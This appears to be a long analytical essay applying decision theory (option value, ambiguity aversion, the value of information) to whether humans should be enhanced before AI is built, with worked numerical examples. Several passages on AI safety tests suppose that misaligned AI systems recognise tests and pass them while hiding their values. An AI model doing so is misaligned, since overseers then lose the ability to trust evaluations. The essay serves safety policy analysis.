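If an action is irreversible, waiting can be valuable even when acting now looks better than never acting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described this value in 1974, using examples such as whether to develop a wilderness. Henry called it option value, and Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and people can learn something while they wait.

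Suppose, again with invented figures, that leaving today's humans in charge is worth 45, building AI now is worth 54, and a delay would reveal for certain whether the AI has good values. People would then build the AI if its values were good and otherwise leave today's humans in charge. That plan is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 45 = 72.

If the delay also carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth 0, the plan is worth 64.8. Waiting without learning anything would be worth only 48.6, so the option value is the difference, 16.2. The gain over building AI now is smaller, 10.8, because the delay itself lowers the expected value by 5.4. Counting the full 16.2 as the benefit of waiting would therefore overstate it by half. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision, though one sets a bound on the other.

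In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of disaster during the delay is below 25%. Few delays would reveal everything about an AI's values, and the limit would be lower if we learned less. Option value also applies to enhancement. Nobody can reverse edits made to a child's genome at conception, which is a reason to learn more before making them.

### One transition or two

Enhancing humans first delays AI, but it also introduces a new kind of mind. Transition risk is the one-off chance of disaster when people introduce a new kind of mind. Background risk is the chance of disaster or death that accumulates while people wait, for example from war or pandemics. A longer wait adds to background risk but does not by itself change transition risk.

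This distinction underlies Bostrom's view that emulations would probably make the first transition safer, but that a second transition, to AI, might follow. *Superintelligence 27* lists his reasons and his doubts about each.

He gave three reasons why emulations might be safer than AI. First, people know more about how human minds perform, but they know little about modified emulations, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. Second, emulations would inherit human values, but an emulation might be accurate enough to do useful work without preserving someone's values, and human values are often not very good. Third, emulations might take over the economy more slowly, which would give people more time to respond but also make it more likely that many powerful groups would compete. The summary expresses doubt that the change would be slower at all.

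Bostrom also had reasons to expect the second transition to be safer than a direct move from today's humans to AI. Emulations would be fast and numerous, so a new AI would not outpace them as suddenly. An AI may be easier to control when its overseers are closer to it in ability, and smarter emulations might think of better ways to control it. The group that developed emulation might also gain enough of a lead to build AI without racing. That lead also carries a risk, because it requires one group to have a great deal of power.

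Even so, two transitions can be more dangerous than one. Research on emulation might also lead instead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's features without copying any person. Bostrom expected this to be worse than AI designed in other ways, so the worst outcome could result from pursuing the best one. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for someone who doubts that today's humans can learn to control AI, worries less about these side effects, and expects emulation and AI to arrive around the same time anyway.

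Bostrom was more favorable to enhancing biological intelligence. He argued that if AI arrives sooner only because people think better, they may do the same intellectual work to prepare for it in less time. He admitted that this would not hold for every danger. He imagined a future weapon that would give any later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. If people learn to avoid war only through long experience, making them smarter would bring the weapon sooner and leave them less time to learn.

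### Calculating the whole sequence

Bostrom did not put numbers on the two transitions, but a simple calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Let *r* be the transition risk if people build AI now, so AI first has a 1 − *r* chance of a good outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that enhancement first has a 95% chance of getting through its own transition and a 90% chance of getting through the wait. AI then arrives, but enhanced humans have multiplied its risk by a factor *k*. The chance of a good outcome is

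0.95 × 0.90 × (1 − *kr*) = 0.855 × (1 − *kr*).

If *k* is 0.5, enhanced humans halve the risk. If *k* is 1, they make no difference, and if it is above 1, they make AI more dangerous. The calculation assumes that a good AI would deal with later dangers, including those of enhancement.

Enhancement first does better when *r* is greater than 0.145 / (1 − 0.855*k*).

| *k* | AI risk above which enhancement first does better |
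|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 1 | Never |

The earlier range of 30% to 90% for AI's chance of good values means a risk of 10% to 70%. The next table gives the chance of a good outcome at both ends of that range and at its midpoint.

| AI risk if built now | AI first | Enhancement first, *k* = 0.5 | Enhancement first, *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
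| 10% | 90% | 81.2% | 77.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 68.4% | 54.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 55.6% | 31.6% |

When *k* is 0.5, maxmin, minimax regret and the midpoint average all favor enhancement first. Its worst case is 55.6%, compared with 30% for AI first, and its largest regret is 8.8 points, compared with 25.6. When *k* is 0.9, maxmin still favors enhancement first, with a worst case of 31.6% compared with 30%. But minimax regret and the midpoint average favor AI first, whose largest regret is 1.6 points, compared with 12.2 for enhancement first. These two rules again always give the same result, and they switch to AI first when *k* rises above about 0.75, while maxmin switches at about 0.93.

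*k* can matter more than how safe enhancement is. With a *k* of 0.5 and an AI risk of 40%, enhancement first would still be the better order if its own transition risk were 16% instead of 5%. With a *k* of 0.9, it would be the worse order even if enhancement were perfectly safe, at 57.6% compared with 60% for AI first. So a decision maker could be right that enhanced humans are safer than AI and still choose the wrong order.

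The 95% figure assumes that enhanced humans live among other people for a time, and that those with bad values seldom gain permanent control. It is higher than the earlier estimate of a 50% to 60% chance of good values because that estimate was for enhanced humans who end up in charge of the future. If enhancement gave one group lasting power, 55% would be more suitable, and enhancement first would have a chance of only about 40% even with a *k* of 0.5.

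The 90% chance of surviving the wait also needs support. If the wait lasted thirty years, it would imply a background risk of about 0.35% a year. At 1% a year, the chance of survival would be 74%, and AI first would lead at the midpoint by 60% to 56% even if *k* were 0.5. Bostrom thought background risk was low compared with the risk from AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei disagrees, citing the absence of any visible alien civilization. Amodei argues that something may stop civilizations before they spread through space, and that it is probably not AI, because an AI that took over would spread visibly. Dangers that come before AI may therefore be greater than they seem. Commenters replied that an AI could destroy its makers without spreading, and that the known dangers do not look deadly enough to explain why we see no alien civilizations.

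People who care mainly about those now alive have another reason against a long wait, since many people alive today will die of ordinary causes before it ends. If "a good outcome" means that today's people live to enjoy it, 90% is far too high for a wait of several decades.

### What supports an estimate of *k*

Nobody has measured *k*, and the evidence is almost all argument. Bostrom's main argument for a low *k* is that AI developers can learn a lot by trial and error, while people who want to control a superintelligence cannot safely do so. Control therefore depends more on exceptional reasoning, which time cannot easily replace. Smarter people should also be more likely to see that the problem is important.

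Benson-Tilsen makes a similar argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He expects brainpower to help most with problems that people must solve on the first attempt, because these require good theory. He thinks enhancement would probably lower the risk from AI, though in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects reasons it might raise that risk. One worry mentioned earlier is that brainpower may help AI development more than safety work, because AI development offers more informative experiments. If very good theorists could make progress on AI safety with little data, the lack of experiments is a reason to want smarter researchers. Otherwise, extra intelligence would mostly speed up AI development.

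His first essay also gives reasons why enhanced people might build less dangerous AI, or none at all. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases and inventing things, there would be less to gain from AI. Smarter developers might also find it harder to ignore the danger. He compares them to someone who understands infection and is immediately afraid of a needle that has just been in a person with HIV, even though the virus is invisible. If most of the smartest people thought AI was too dangerous to build, developers would also find it harder to dismiss critics as ignorant.

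These arguments depend on the danger being clear to someone who understood it. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that very smart people can persuade themselves of convenient falsehoods, though he thinks this is harder when the danger feels concrete. Cheaper research and greater wealth could also make AI easier to build, even if fewer people needed it.

Numerical estimates are rare. *New cause area*, an essay in favor of human enhancement, guesses that having a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by roughly a percentage point. This figure is not an estimate of *k*, because it also depends on whether AI arrives before enhancement does. The essay also expresses uncertainty about whether enhancement would help at all.

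Dividing a guess about *k* into cases makes it easier to criticize. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enhanced people cut AI risk to a tenth, a 30% chance that they make no difference, and a 20% chance that they raise it by 30%. Then *k* is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.3, or 0.61. Moving 20 percentage points from the best case to the worst raises *k* to 0.85. Both estimates are invented and easy to defend, but they fall on opposite sides of 0.75, where the midpoint verdict changes.

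The factor *k* may also depend on how dangerous AI is. If AI is risky because controlling it is nearly impossible, enhanced people may not help much, but they might almost completely solve an easier control problem. Suppose *k* is 0.3 when the risk is 10% and 0.9 when the risk is 70%. Enhanced people then help least when the risk is highest, so if the two cases are equally likely, AI first leads by 60% to 57%, even though the average *k* of 0.6 seems low enough to favor enhancement first.

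### Whether ambiguity is a reason to wait

Economists have found that unknown odds can be a reason to wait or to act sooner, depending on where the ambiguity lies. In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2001), an unemployed worker decides how long to keep looking for a better wage. When the odds are known, a wider spread of wages makes the worker hold out for more, because the worker can refuse bad offers. Less confidence about the odds, which is what "Knightian uncertainty" or ambiguity refers to, makes the worker settle for less. *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011) reports the same pattern in a laboratory, where people stopped searching sooner when they did not know the distribution of points on offer.

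The same two economists reached the opposite result for a company deciding when to build a factory. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002), the company owns a patent but does not know how quickly its profits will grow. A company that uses maxmin assumes the lowest plausible growth rate. This lowers the value of building now more than it lowers the value of waiting, because a company that waits can still decide not to build. Ambiguity therefore delays the investment.

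*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) distinguishes ambiguity about waiting from ambiguity about acting. A worker who accepts a job knows the wage, so only the result of waiting is ambiguous, and this makes a cautious person act sooner. A company that builds a factory still doesn't know its future profits, so the payoff of acting is ambiguous too, which is a reason for a cautious company to act later. When both are ambiguous, either effect can be stronger.

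Their example is an investment that costs 145 in a project now worth 100. The project's value rises or falls by half in each of two periods. If it first rises to 150, investing at once makes a sure profit of 5. Waiting another period would make a profit of 80 if the value rose again. At even odds and with a steep discount, that chance is worth 8, so waiting is better. But if the probability of another rise could be as low as a quarter, a cautious investor values waiting at only 4 and invests immediately.

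In the earlier example, either waiting to learn an AI's values or building it now can be the better choice. Building it now is worth 90 times the probability that its values are good, and waiting still reveals those values with certainty. The figures are invented.

| What is ambiguous | Build AI now: midpoint, lowest | Wait: midpoint, lowest | Midpoint favors | Maxmin favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
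| Background risk, from 5% to 35%, when AI's chance of good values is a known 60% | 54, 54 | 57.6, 46.8 | Waiting | Building now |
| AI's chance of good values, from 30% to 90%, when background risk is a known 30% | 54, 27 | 50.4, 41 | Building now | Waiting |

Choosing enhancement first is a way of waiting, and *k* affects only the outcome of waiting, so doubt about *k* gives a cautious person a reason to build AI sooner. If *k* could be anything from 0.5 to 1 and AI risk anything from 10% to 70%, the worst case is about 26% for enhancement first and 30% for AI first. Maxmin then favors AI first, although it favored enhancement first when *k* was known to be either 0.5 or 0.9. Someone who treats the values of AI as ambiguous but uses a single hopeful figure for *k* is being cautious about only one of the two options.

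A cautious person who plans to wait can also end up abandoning that plan partway through. *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) includes an example with two steps, each of which goes up or down. Waiting until the end gives 6 if the steps go in different directions and 0 if they go the same way. Stopping after one step gives 3 if it went up and 1 if it went down. The chance of going up is either a third at both steps or two thirds at both. At the start, the chance that the steps will differ is four ninths in either case, so waiting until the end is worth about 2.67. But after a step up, the worst case is a two-thirds chance of another step up, which makes waiting worth only 2, so the person stops and takes the 3.

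Someone who foresees this, and reasons backward using the worst case at each step, values the gamble at only about 2.33. They would accept a sure 2.5 at the start instead, although their original plan was worth more. Riedel shows that the conflict disappears if the set of priors is time-consistent, meaning it also includes every prior that combines an early part of one with a later part of another. In the example, the person would have to allow for a one-third chance of going up at the first step and a two-thirds chance at the second.

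A government that plans to hold AI back until enhanced humans arrive should check for the same problem. Its set of priors should include combinations such as low background risk at first and high risk later, even if no single expert predicts them. Otherwise, officials may put enhancement first because it looks best at the start, then abandon it halfway when they apply the same cautious rule to the remaining years. They would have accepted the risks of enhancement and some of the losses from waiting, and would still face AI before enhanced humans were ready to make it safer.

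## What to test before committing

Before choosing, people could learn more by testing AI systems or by observing people who have had modest enhancements. A test's value depends on its reliability, and when nobody knows how reliable it is, following some cautious rules would mean refusing it even if it is free.

### A test of known reliability

Suppose everyone agrees that an AI has a 60% chance of having good values, and that enhanced humans are worth exactly 53 (all figures in this section are invented for illustration). A good AI is still worth 90 and a bad one 0, so an untested AI is worth 54. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 systems, 54 of the 60 good ones and 4 of the 40 bad ones would pass. A pass raises the chance of good values to 54/58, or 93%, and a fail lowers it to 6/42, or 14%.

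The table multiplies the chance of each result by what each option would be worth after it.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI | 48.6 | 5.4 | 54 |
| Enhance humans | 30.7 | 22.3 | 53 |
| Better option after each result | 48.6 | 22.3 | 70.9 |

Someone who builds the AI after a pass and chooses enhancement after a fail gets 70.9 on average. The value of the information is 16.9, the improvement over the best choice without it.

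The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected value. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the short proof. If *g*(*k*, *j*) is the entry for result *k* and option *j*, then

Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*).

Adding up the larger entry in each column gives at least as much as adding up each row and picking the larger total. The totals are equal only if the same option is best after every result. Skyrms found that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

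The theorem assumes that the test does not change what it measures. Skyrms illustrates how a test can break this assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights a match to check that it is dry. A test that gives a dangerous AI real opportunities to do harm breaks the assumption more seriously. The theorem also requires people to know that they will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best option.

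A test becomes less valuable as bad systems get better at passing it.

| Share of bad systems that pass | Chance of good values after a pass | Chance after a fail | Value of the best plan | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 14% | 70.9 | 16.9 |
| 30% | 82% | 18% | 66.6 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 73% | 23% | 62.4 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 66% | 33% | 58.1 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 54 | 0 |
| 100% | 57% | 100% | 55.2 | 1.2 |

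At 90%, good and bad systems pass equally often, so the result doesn't help tell them apart. In the last row, a fail proves that the AI is good. This could happen if every bad system recognized the test and made sure to pass it, while some good systems failed by mistake.

### When nobody knows how many bad systems pass

Current models often suspect that they are being tested, so a decision maker might not know which row of the table applies. If the share of bad systems that pass could be anything from 10% to 100%, the chance of good values could be anywhere from 57% to 93% after a pass, and from 14% to 100% after a fail. Before the test it was exactly 60%, so either result leaves the decision maker less certain about the odds.

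Statisticians call this dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision and notes that it conflicts with Good's result.

Dilation occurs here because the worst case after a pass and the worst case after a fail come from different rows of the table. A pass lowers the chance only if nearly all bad systems pass, while a fail lowers it a lot only if few of them do. In any single row, the chances after the two results average out to 60%, so one result can lower the chance only if the other raises it.

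Someone who uses maxmin considers the worst case separately after each result. AI is worth at least 51.7 after a pass and at least 12.9 after a fail. Both are below enhancement's 53, so they would choose enhancement whatever the result, but they would have built the AI without the test. If they foresee this, they value taking the test at 53 and skipping it at 54, so they would give up as much as 1 point to avoid the test, even if it were free.

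The same person would still refuse the test if enhanced humans were worth only 50, so fixing their value at 53 does not cause the problem. At 50, the person would build the AI after a pass and choose enhancement after a fail, but the worst case for that plan is 51.6, which is still below 54.

Dilation also depends on how people update their beliefs. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that choosing an updating rule also means making an assumption about how information came to be missing. For AI tests, this means asking why a result was published. If a company announces passes but not failures, both an announced pass and silence are informative. The decision maker should interpret them using the company's publishing habits as well as the test's reliability.

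### The case against ambiguity aversion over time

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, regard this kind of behavior as a reason to reject ambiguity aversion altogether. They argue that the choices in Ellsberg's urn experiments look reasonable only because each is made once, with no chance to learn. A statistician should be embarrassed to leave available data unexamined, and so should anyone who would pay not to see it.

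Another example uses Ellsberg's three-color urn, except that black is the color with a known chance of a third. Before the draw, a person can pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the person bets on black or red, again for 10. Someone who uses maxmin and sticks to their original plan will pay a fee of 3 and then bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. If the fee is 4, they will not pay it and will bet on black. Once they know the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in whether they have paid the fee, so they are letting a sunk cost determine the bet.

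A person who doesn't stick to the plan can do even worse. They pay the fee intending to bet on red, learn that the ball is not yellow, and switch to black because its worst case is now better. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that such a person can end up with less, whatever the ball's color, than another plan available at the start would have paid.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that people who are averse to ambiguity would like to be free to have any attitude to ambiguity, to ignore possibilities that can no longer happen, and to carry out the plans they make. They can fully have any two of these but not all three, and can reasonably disagree about which to give up.

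*Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds that the smooth rule also needs a special condition to avoid this conflict. In this test, however, the smooth rule works well. With a square root and equal initial weights on pass rates of 10% and 100% for bad systems, it scores AI at 63.0 after a pass and 18.7 after a fail, so it recommends taking the test and following the result. The result changes the smooth rule's weights on the two pass rates, whereas maxmin still uses the worst pass rate, however unlikely the result has made it.

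### Enlarging the set of priors

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002), Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep maxmin but require the set of priors to be "rectangular", which is another name for the time-consistent sets that combine early and later parts of different priors. They prove that, under their model's other assumptions, someone who updates every prior in such a set will carry out their own plans.

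To make the set of priors rectangular for the AI test, the decision maker has to add a prior with a 58% chance of a pass, a 57% chance of good values after a pass, and a 14% chance after a fail. No single pass rate for bad systems gives all three numbers. Under this prior, AI's chance of good values is 0.58 × 57% + 0.42 × 14%, or about 39%, and AI is worth about 35. Maxmin then favors enhancement both before and after the test, so the plan never changes.

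This makes the choices consistent but reverses the original choice. Everyone agreed that AI had a 60% chance of having good values, and a test of uncertain quality is no reason to treat the chance as 39%. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the same difficulty in their Ellsberg urn example, where the larger set reverses a choice they find intuitive. They also say that the set used for choosing need not match the probabilities someone actually thinks possible. That makes the 39% easier to accept for planning, but a government would have trouble defending it to the public as an estimate.

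This approach works better when people naturally form beliefs one step at a time than it does for a one-off test. For example, people might form a belief about the background risk in each year of holding AI back.

Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, defends rectangular sets differently, arguing that agreeing to receive information can itself change a person's beliefs. Someone who refuses a test and someone who accepts it expect to learn different things, so they may start with different sets of priors. Hill proves that information has no negative value for a maxmin chooser, whatever options are available, if and only if the set of priors after accepting lies inside the set after refusing. For the AI test, a rectangular set can meet this condition only if it contains a single pass rate for bad systems, and that rate is unknown.

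Hill interprets refusals of information as cases where accepting it would mean losing other information the person expected to receive. For example, an investor might reasonably refuse a report on a drug trial if it would replace a more useful one. This interpretation does not seem to fit the AI test, because a government that sees the result would not lose any of its other evidence.

### Planning around a change of mind

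Siniscalchi prefers consistent planning, in which people predict what they will choose later and pick the best plan that they will actually follow. On this view, a person refuses the AI test because accepting would lead to a later choice that they currently regard as worse, not because they dislike information. If they could commit to a plan in advance, information would never hurt, because they could plan to ignore it.

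Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes to avoid temptation, because the craving is a physical fact. But they argue that someone who is averse to ambiguity could simply change how they think about the problem. Siniscalchi replies that we should assume the person has already reconsidered and decided to keep these preferences, in which case the complaint amounts to saying that Al-Najjar and Weinstein would choose differently. Siniscalchi's later paper, *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011), derives consistent planning from assumptions about how a person ranks whole decision trees.

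Consistent planning prevents people from paying for a test and then wasting it, but it doesn't improve the advice to refuse a free test that might be worth 16.9 points. A government also can't always avoid learning a result, since a foreign institute or a rival company might publish it. If officials expected a result next year and knew it would make them abandon AI, consistent planning could lead them to commit to AI this year. Rushing to build an AI before evidence about its safety arrives would be a serious mistake, so consistent planning explains this behavior better than it justifies it.

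In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. Levi's rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one prior, is permissive in this way. After either result of the AI test, it allows both AI and enhancement. The decision maker may therefore take the test and build the AI only if it passes, but may also build the AI only if it fails, so the rule gives little guidance.

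### Committing to a response

A decision maker who can commit to a response before the test has four simple plans to choose from. The table gives each plan's lowest and highest expected value as the pass rate for bad systems varies from 10% to 100%.

| Plan | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI whatever the result | 54 | 54 |
| Choose enhancement whatever the result | 53 | 53 |
| Build AI after a pass, choose enhancement after a fail | 51.8 | 70.9 |
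| Choose enhancement after a pass, build AI after a fail | 36.1 | 55.2 |

Maxmin selects the first plan. Committing to it therefore removes any reason to accept a loss to avoid the test, but it also requires the government to build an AI that has failed. If bad systems might pass 90% of the time, no plan can be guaranteed to beat 54, because the result would carry no information at that pass rate.

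A promise to build a failed AI would also be hard to keep. Officials could keep it by updating only the priors that still support the original plan, an approach developed by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff. They would have to discard every pass rate for bad systems below about 89.5% to go ahead after a fail, and every rate above about 94% to go ahead after a pass. Their beliefs about the test would then depend on its result, and they would treat a fail as a reason to think the test was unreliable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this method for much the same reason, and their objection seems right for safety tests.

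Most people would expect a government to follow the third plan. Compared with ignoring the test, it loses at most 2.2 points and could gain 16.9. Minimax regret selects it from the four plans, with a worst regret of 3.4 compared with 16.9 for building the AI regardless. Its average value is 61.3 when the pass rates are weighted equally. Committing in advance is therefore a good idea, but it helps more when the decision maker chooses the plan by minimax regret or by this average than by maxmin.

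### Choosing a test with limits on its error

A better test can remove the conflict without anyone changing their decision rule. If researchers can show that fewer than 89.5% of bad systems pass, the worst case for the third plan rises above 54, and taking the test becomes the best choice under maxmin. If the limit were 50% of bad systems, the worst case would be 62.4.

The limit on how many bad systems pass the test has to be stricter if the initial chance that AI has good values is also ambiguous. If that chance ranges from 30% to 90%, as before, maxmin favors enhancement before testing because its worst case is 53, compared with 27 for AI. A test can then improve on 53 in the worst case only if fewer than about 27% of bad systems pass.

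To estimate the pass rate, researchers could deliberately train systems to have bad values and count how many pass. If 10 of 100 independently trained systems passed, the 95% confidence interval would extend to about 18%, which meets even the stricter limit. But this interval accounts only for sampling error, and the systems that matter most may be bad in ways nobody thought to train. Researchers should include systems that know about the test and have learned to hide their values, and should set a higher upper bound on the pass rate than the data alone suggest.

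Repeating the same doubtful test widens the range of estimates for the chance that an AI has good values. After one pass, the range is 57% to 93%. After two passes, it is 55% to 99%, assuming each system's two results are independent. The low estimates assume that all bad systems pass every time, and the high ones assume that only 10% pass each time. Adding a test with a different weakness helps more, such as one that examines the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

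Officials should also decide how they will respond to each result before anyone sees it. For example, a government could announce that a pass permits the next stage of development only if the pass rate for bad systems is below a stated limit, and that a fail stops development until an independent group has found the cause. Officials should also decide in advance how many times a developer may retrain and retest a failed system. A developer who keeps retraining until a system passes may be selecting for systems that are good at passing, in which case the original pass rate for bad systems would no longer apply.

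### Enhancing people in small steps

Researchers can study enhanced people by making small changes and observing the results over several years. This could show how likely enhanced people are to have good values, or whether a particular group actually has them, which could be much more valuable to know. Suppose the chance that enhanced people have good values is equally likely to be 50% or 60%. Learning which is correct would raise the expected value by only 1 point, because enhancement would be worth either 50 or 56 and AI would still be available at 54. Learning whether a particular group has good values, before it gains lasting power, would raise the expected value by 14.3 points, to 0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 54, or 68.3. This assumes that people can still turn to AI if the group turns out badly.

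The second kind of information takes longer to get. A child whose genome was edited at conception would need about twenty years to become an adult whose trustworthiness with responsibility others could judge. If background risk were 1% a year and a disaster were worth 0, waiting twenty years would reduce the 68.3 to 55.9, barely more than the 54 from building AI now. Beyond about 23 years, waiting would be worse than building AI now, even if observation revealed everything. Enhancements for adults could provide evidence sooner.

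If researchers increase people's intelligence, the number of people enhanced and the power those people hold all at once, they won't know which change caused a problem. It would be better to change one at a time and compare enhanced people with unenhanced siblings raised in the same family. Each step should also be small enough that the people already observed are a reasonable guide to the next group. For example, someone who gained 15 IQ points is better evidence about a person who gains 20 than about an upgraded emulation.

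Even a good record would not rule out serious abuse of trust. If researchers followed 100 enhanced people for ten years and none of them seriously abused a position of trust, the ten-year rate of such abuse could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to similar people with similar power. Enhanced people may also know they are being watched, and a capable manipulator could behave well for years.

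The calculation for AI tests applies to people too. If nobody knows how many manipulators would maintain a good reputation, observation can widen the range of beliefs about enhanced people. Still, it is probably harder to deceive family, colleagues and rivals for ten years than to pass a short test, especially when some of the observers are equally enhanced. Enhancing people in stages therefore has an advantage over a single assessment of character or a single test of an AI, so a fair comparison would also give AI systems more responsibility in small steps, as long as people could still take it away.

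### Recording what would reverse the choice

Before testing, the decision maker should write down which findings would change the choice. With enhanced humans at 53 and AI at 54, the record might include these entries.

| Finding | Point at which the choice changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of good values | Falls below 58.9% | Choose enhancement |
| Enhanced humans' chance of good values | Rises above 56.7% | Choose enhancement |
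| Pass rate for bad systems | Known to be between 89.5% and 94% | Ignore the test, since neither result would change the choice |
| Years needed to observe enhanced people, at 1% background risk a year | More than 23 | Don't delay AI for this evidence alone |

Each entry assumes that the other figures stay the same, so the decision maker has to recalculate the limits when any figure changes. The record should also name who decides whether a limit has been crossed. An AI company benefits from finding that its system passed, and a clinic that sells enhancement benefits from finding that its patients are trustworthy, so neither should decide alone.

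## Whether the preferred order can be carried out

A government that prefers enhancement first has to prevent AI more capable than people from being built until enhancement is complete. In the earlier comparison of the two orders, this delay was about thirty years. Whether a delay that long is realistic depends on how fast both technologies are advancing and whether every developer who could build such AI sooner would agree to wait.

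### How long enhancement would take

Parents can already buy embryo selection for intelligence. Nucleus Genomics screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts their intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports that the company's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, and that outside organizations question the model's accuracy. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, choosing the highest would add about seven points compared with choosing at random. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ, the figure Benson-Tilsen used, would add between five and six points if it predicted IQ as well among siblings as among unrelated people.

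Editing is much further behind. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is still using cells to test its technology for repairing defective genes. The company aims to prevent disease, which may take a single correction, whereas a large gain in intelligence would take a great many changes. Benson-Tilsen thinks geneticists already know enough about which variants matter, and that most of the remaining work is in stem-cell biology. After that, he allows another 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up.

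Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen still expects it to take decades. Nobody knows how to make an adult brain much more intelligent, each experiment could last months or years, and researchers have nothing like the genetic data that billions of living people provide. He would probably switch to adult methods if somebody funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expects emulation to take longer than germline editing.

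| Method | Position in late 2026 | Main delay | First enhanced adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | On sale, with small and disputed gains | Childhood | About 2047 |
| Germline editing for intelligence | Companies are testing repairs to disease genes in cells | Stem-cell methods, then childhood | About 2057, if the methods take ten years (an invented figure) |
| Adult enhancement | No known method gives a large gain | Slow experiments, one after another | Probably decades away |
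| Emulation | No working human emulation | Scanning and modeling the brain | Later than editing, in Benson-Tilsen's view |

AI developers work much faster, because they can test a new model as soon as they have trained it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026 or a few years later. No current system is better than people at everything. But the leading models already complete long technical tasks by themselves and have produced original mathematics, so it would be reckless to assume that AI will take thirty years to surpass people at the remaining tasks.

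### Enhancement beside an AI race

Yudkowsky and Soares, who favor enhancement, write on the If Anyone Builds It website that it cannot be pursued alongside AI development. They envision a large number of enhanced researchers with years or decades to work on AI safety. Even if medical advances produced such researchers soon, they argue, those researchers probably could not design a safe superintelligence in the middle of an arms race. They conclude that the first step is to shut down the AI companies.

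*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* also casts doubt on brain implants, comparing enhanced people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. Screens already deliver words about as fast as a brain can use them, so a useful implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and skills. Scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores either. If they began to learn this, AI researchers might use the partial knowledge before anyone could build such an implant.

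Benson-Tilsen also wants a halt, but he thinks enhancement is worth pursuing without one because AI may take longer than expected. He concedes that germline methods would be almost useless if AI more capable than people arrived within 15 years. To show how useful they could be if it takes longer, he assumes that the chance of such AI arriving, if it hasn't already, is the same each year. The table applies that assumption to several lead times.

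| Chance that AI arrives each year | Still no such AI after 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 45% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

At 5% a year, having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 raises the chance that they arrive in time by about five percentage points. At 10% a year, it raises the chance by about one point. Even one point is a lot when the danger is extinction. So few people work on enhancement that another researcher might make a noticeable difference.

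His case for the slower forecasts is weaker. He argues that AI models owe most of their abilities to copying human work, and that people remain well ahead at learning from few examples and inventing new concepts. The original results that AI produced during 2026 count against the claim about new concepts. His better argument doesn't depend on the forecast. A halt gives people time, but they still have to work out how to use it, so bringing a solution forward by a year is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer.

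### Bostrom's launch condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, whom surgery might kill at once but who will eventually die of the disease without it.

The simplest version of his model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

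(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life. The condition becomes

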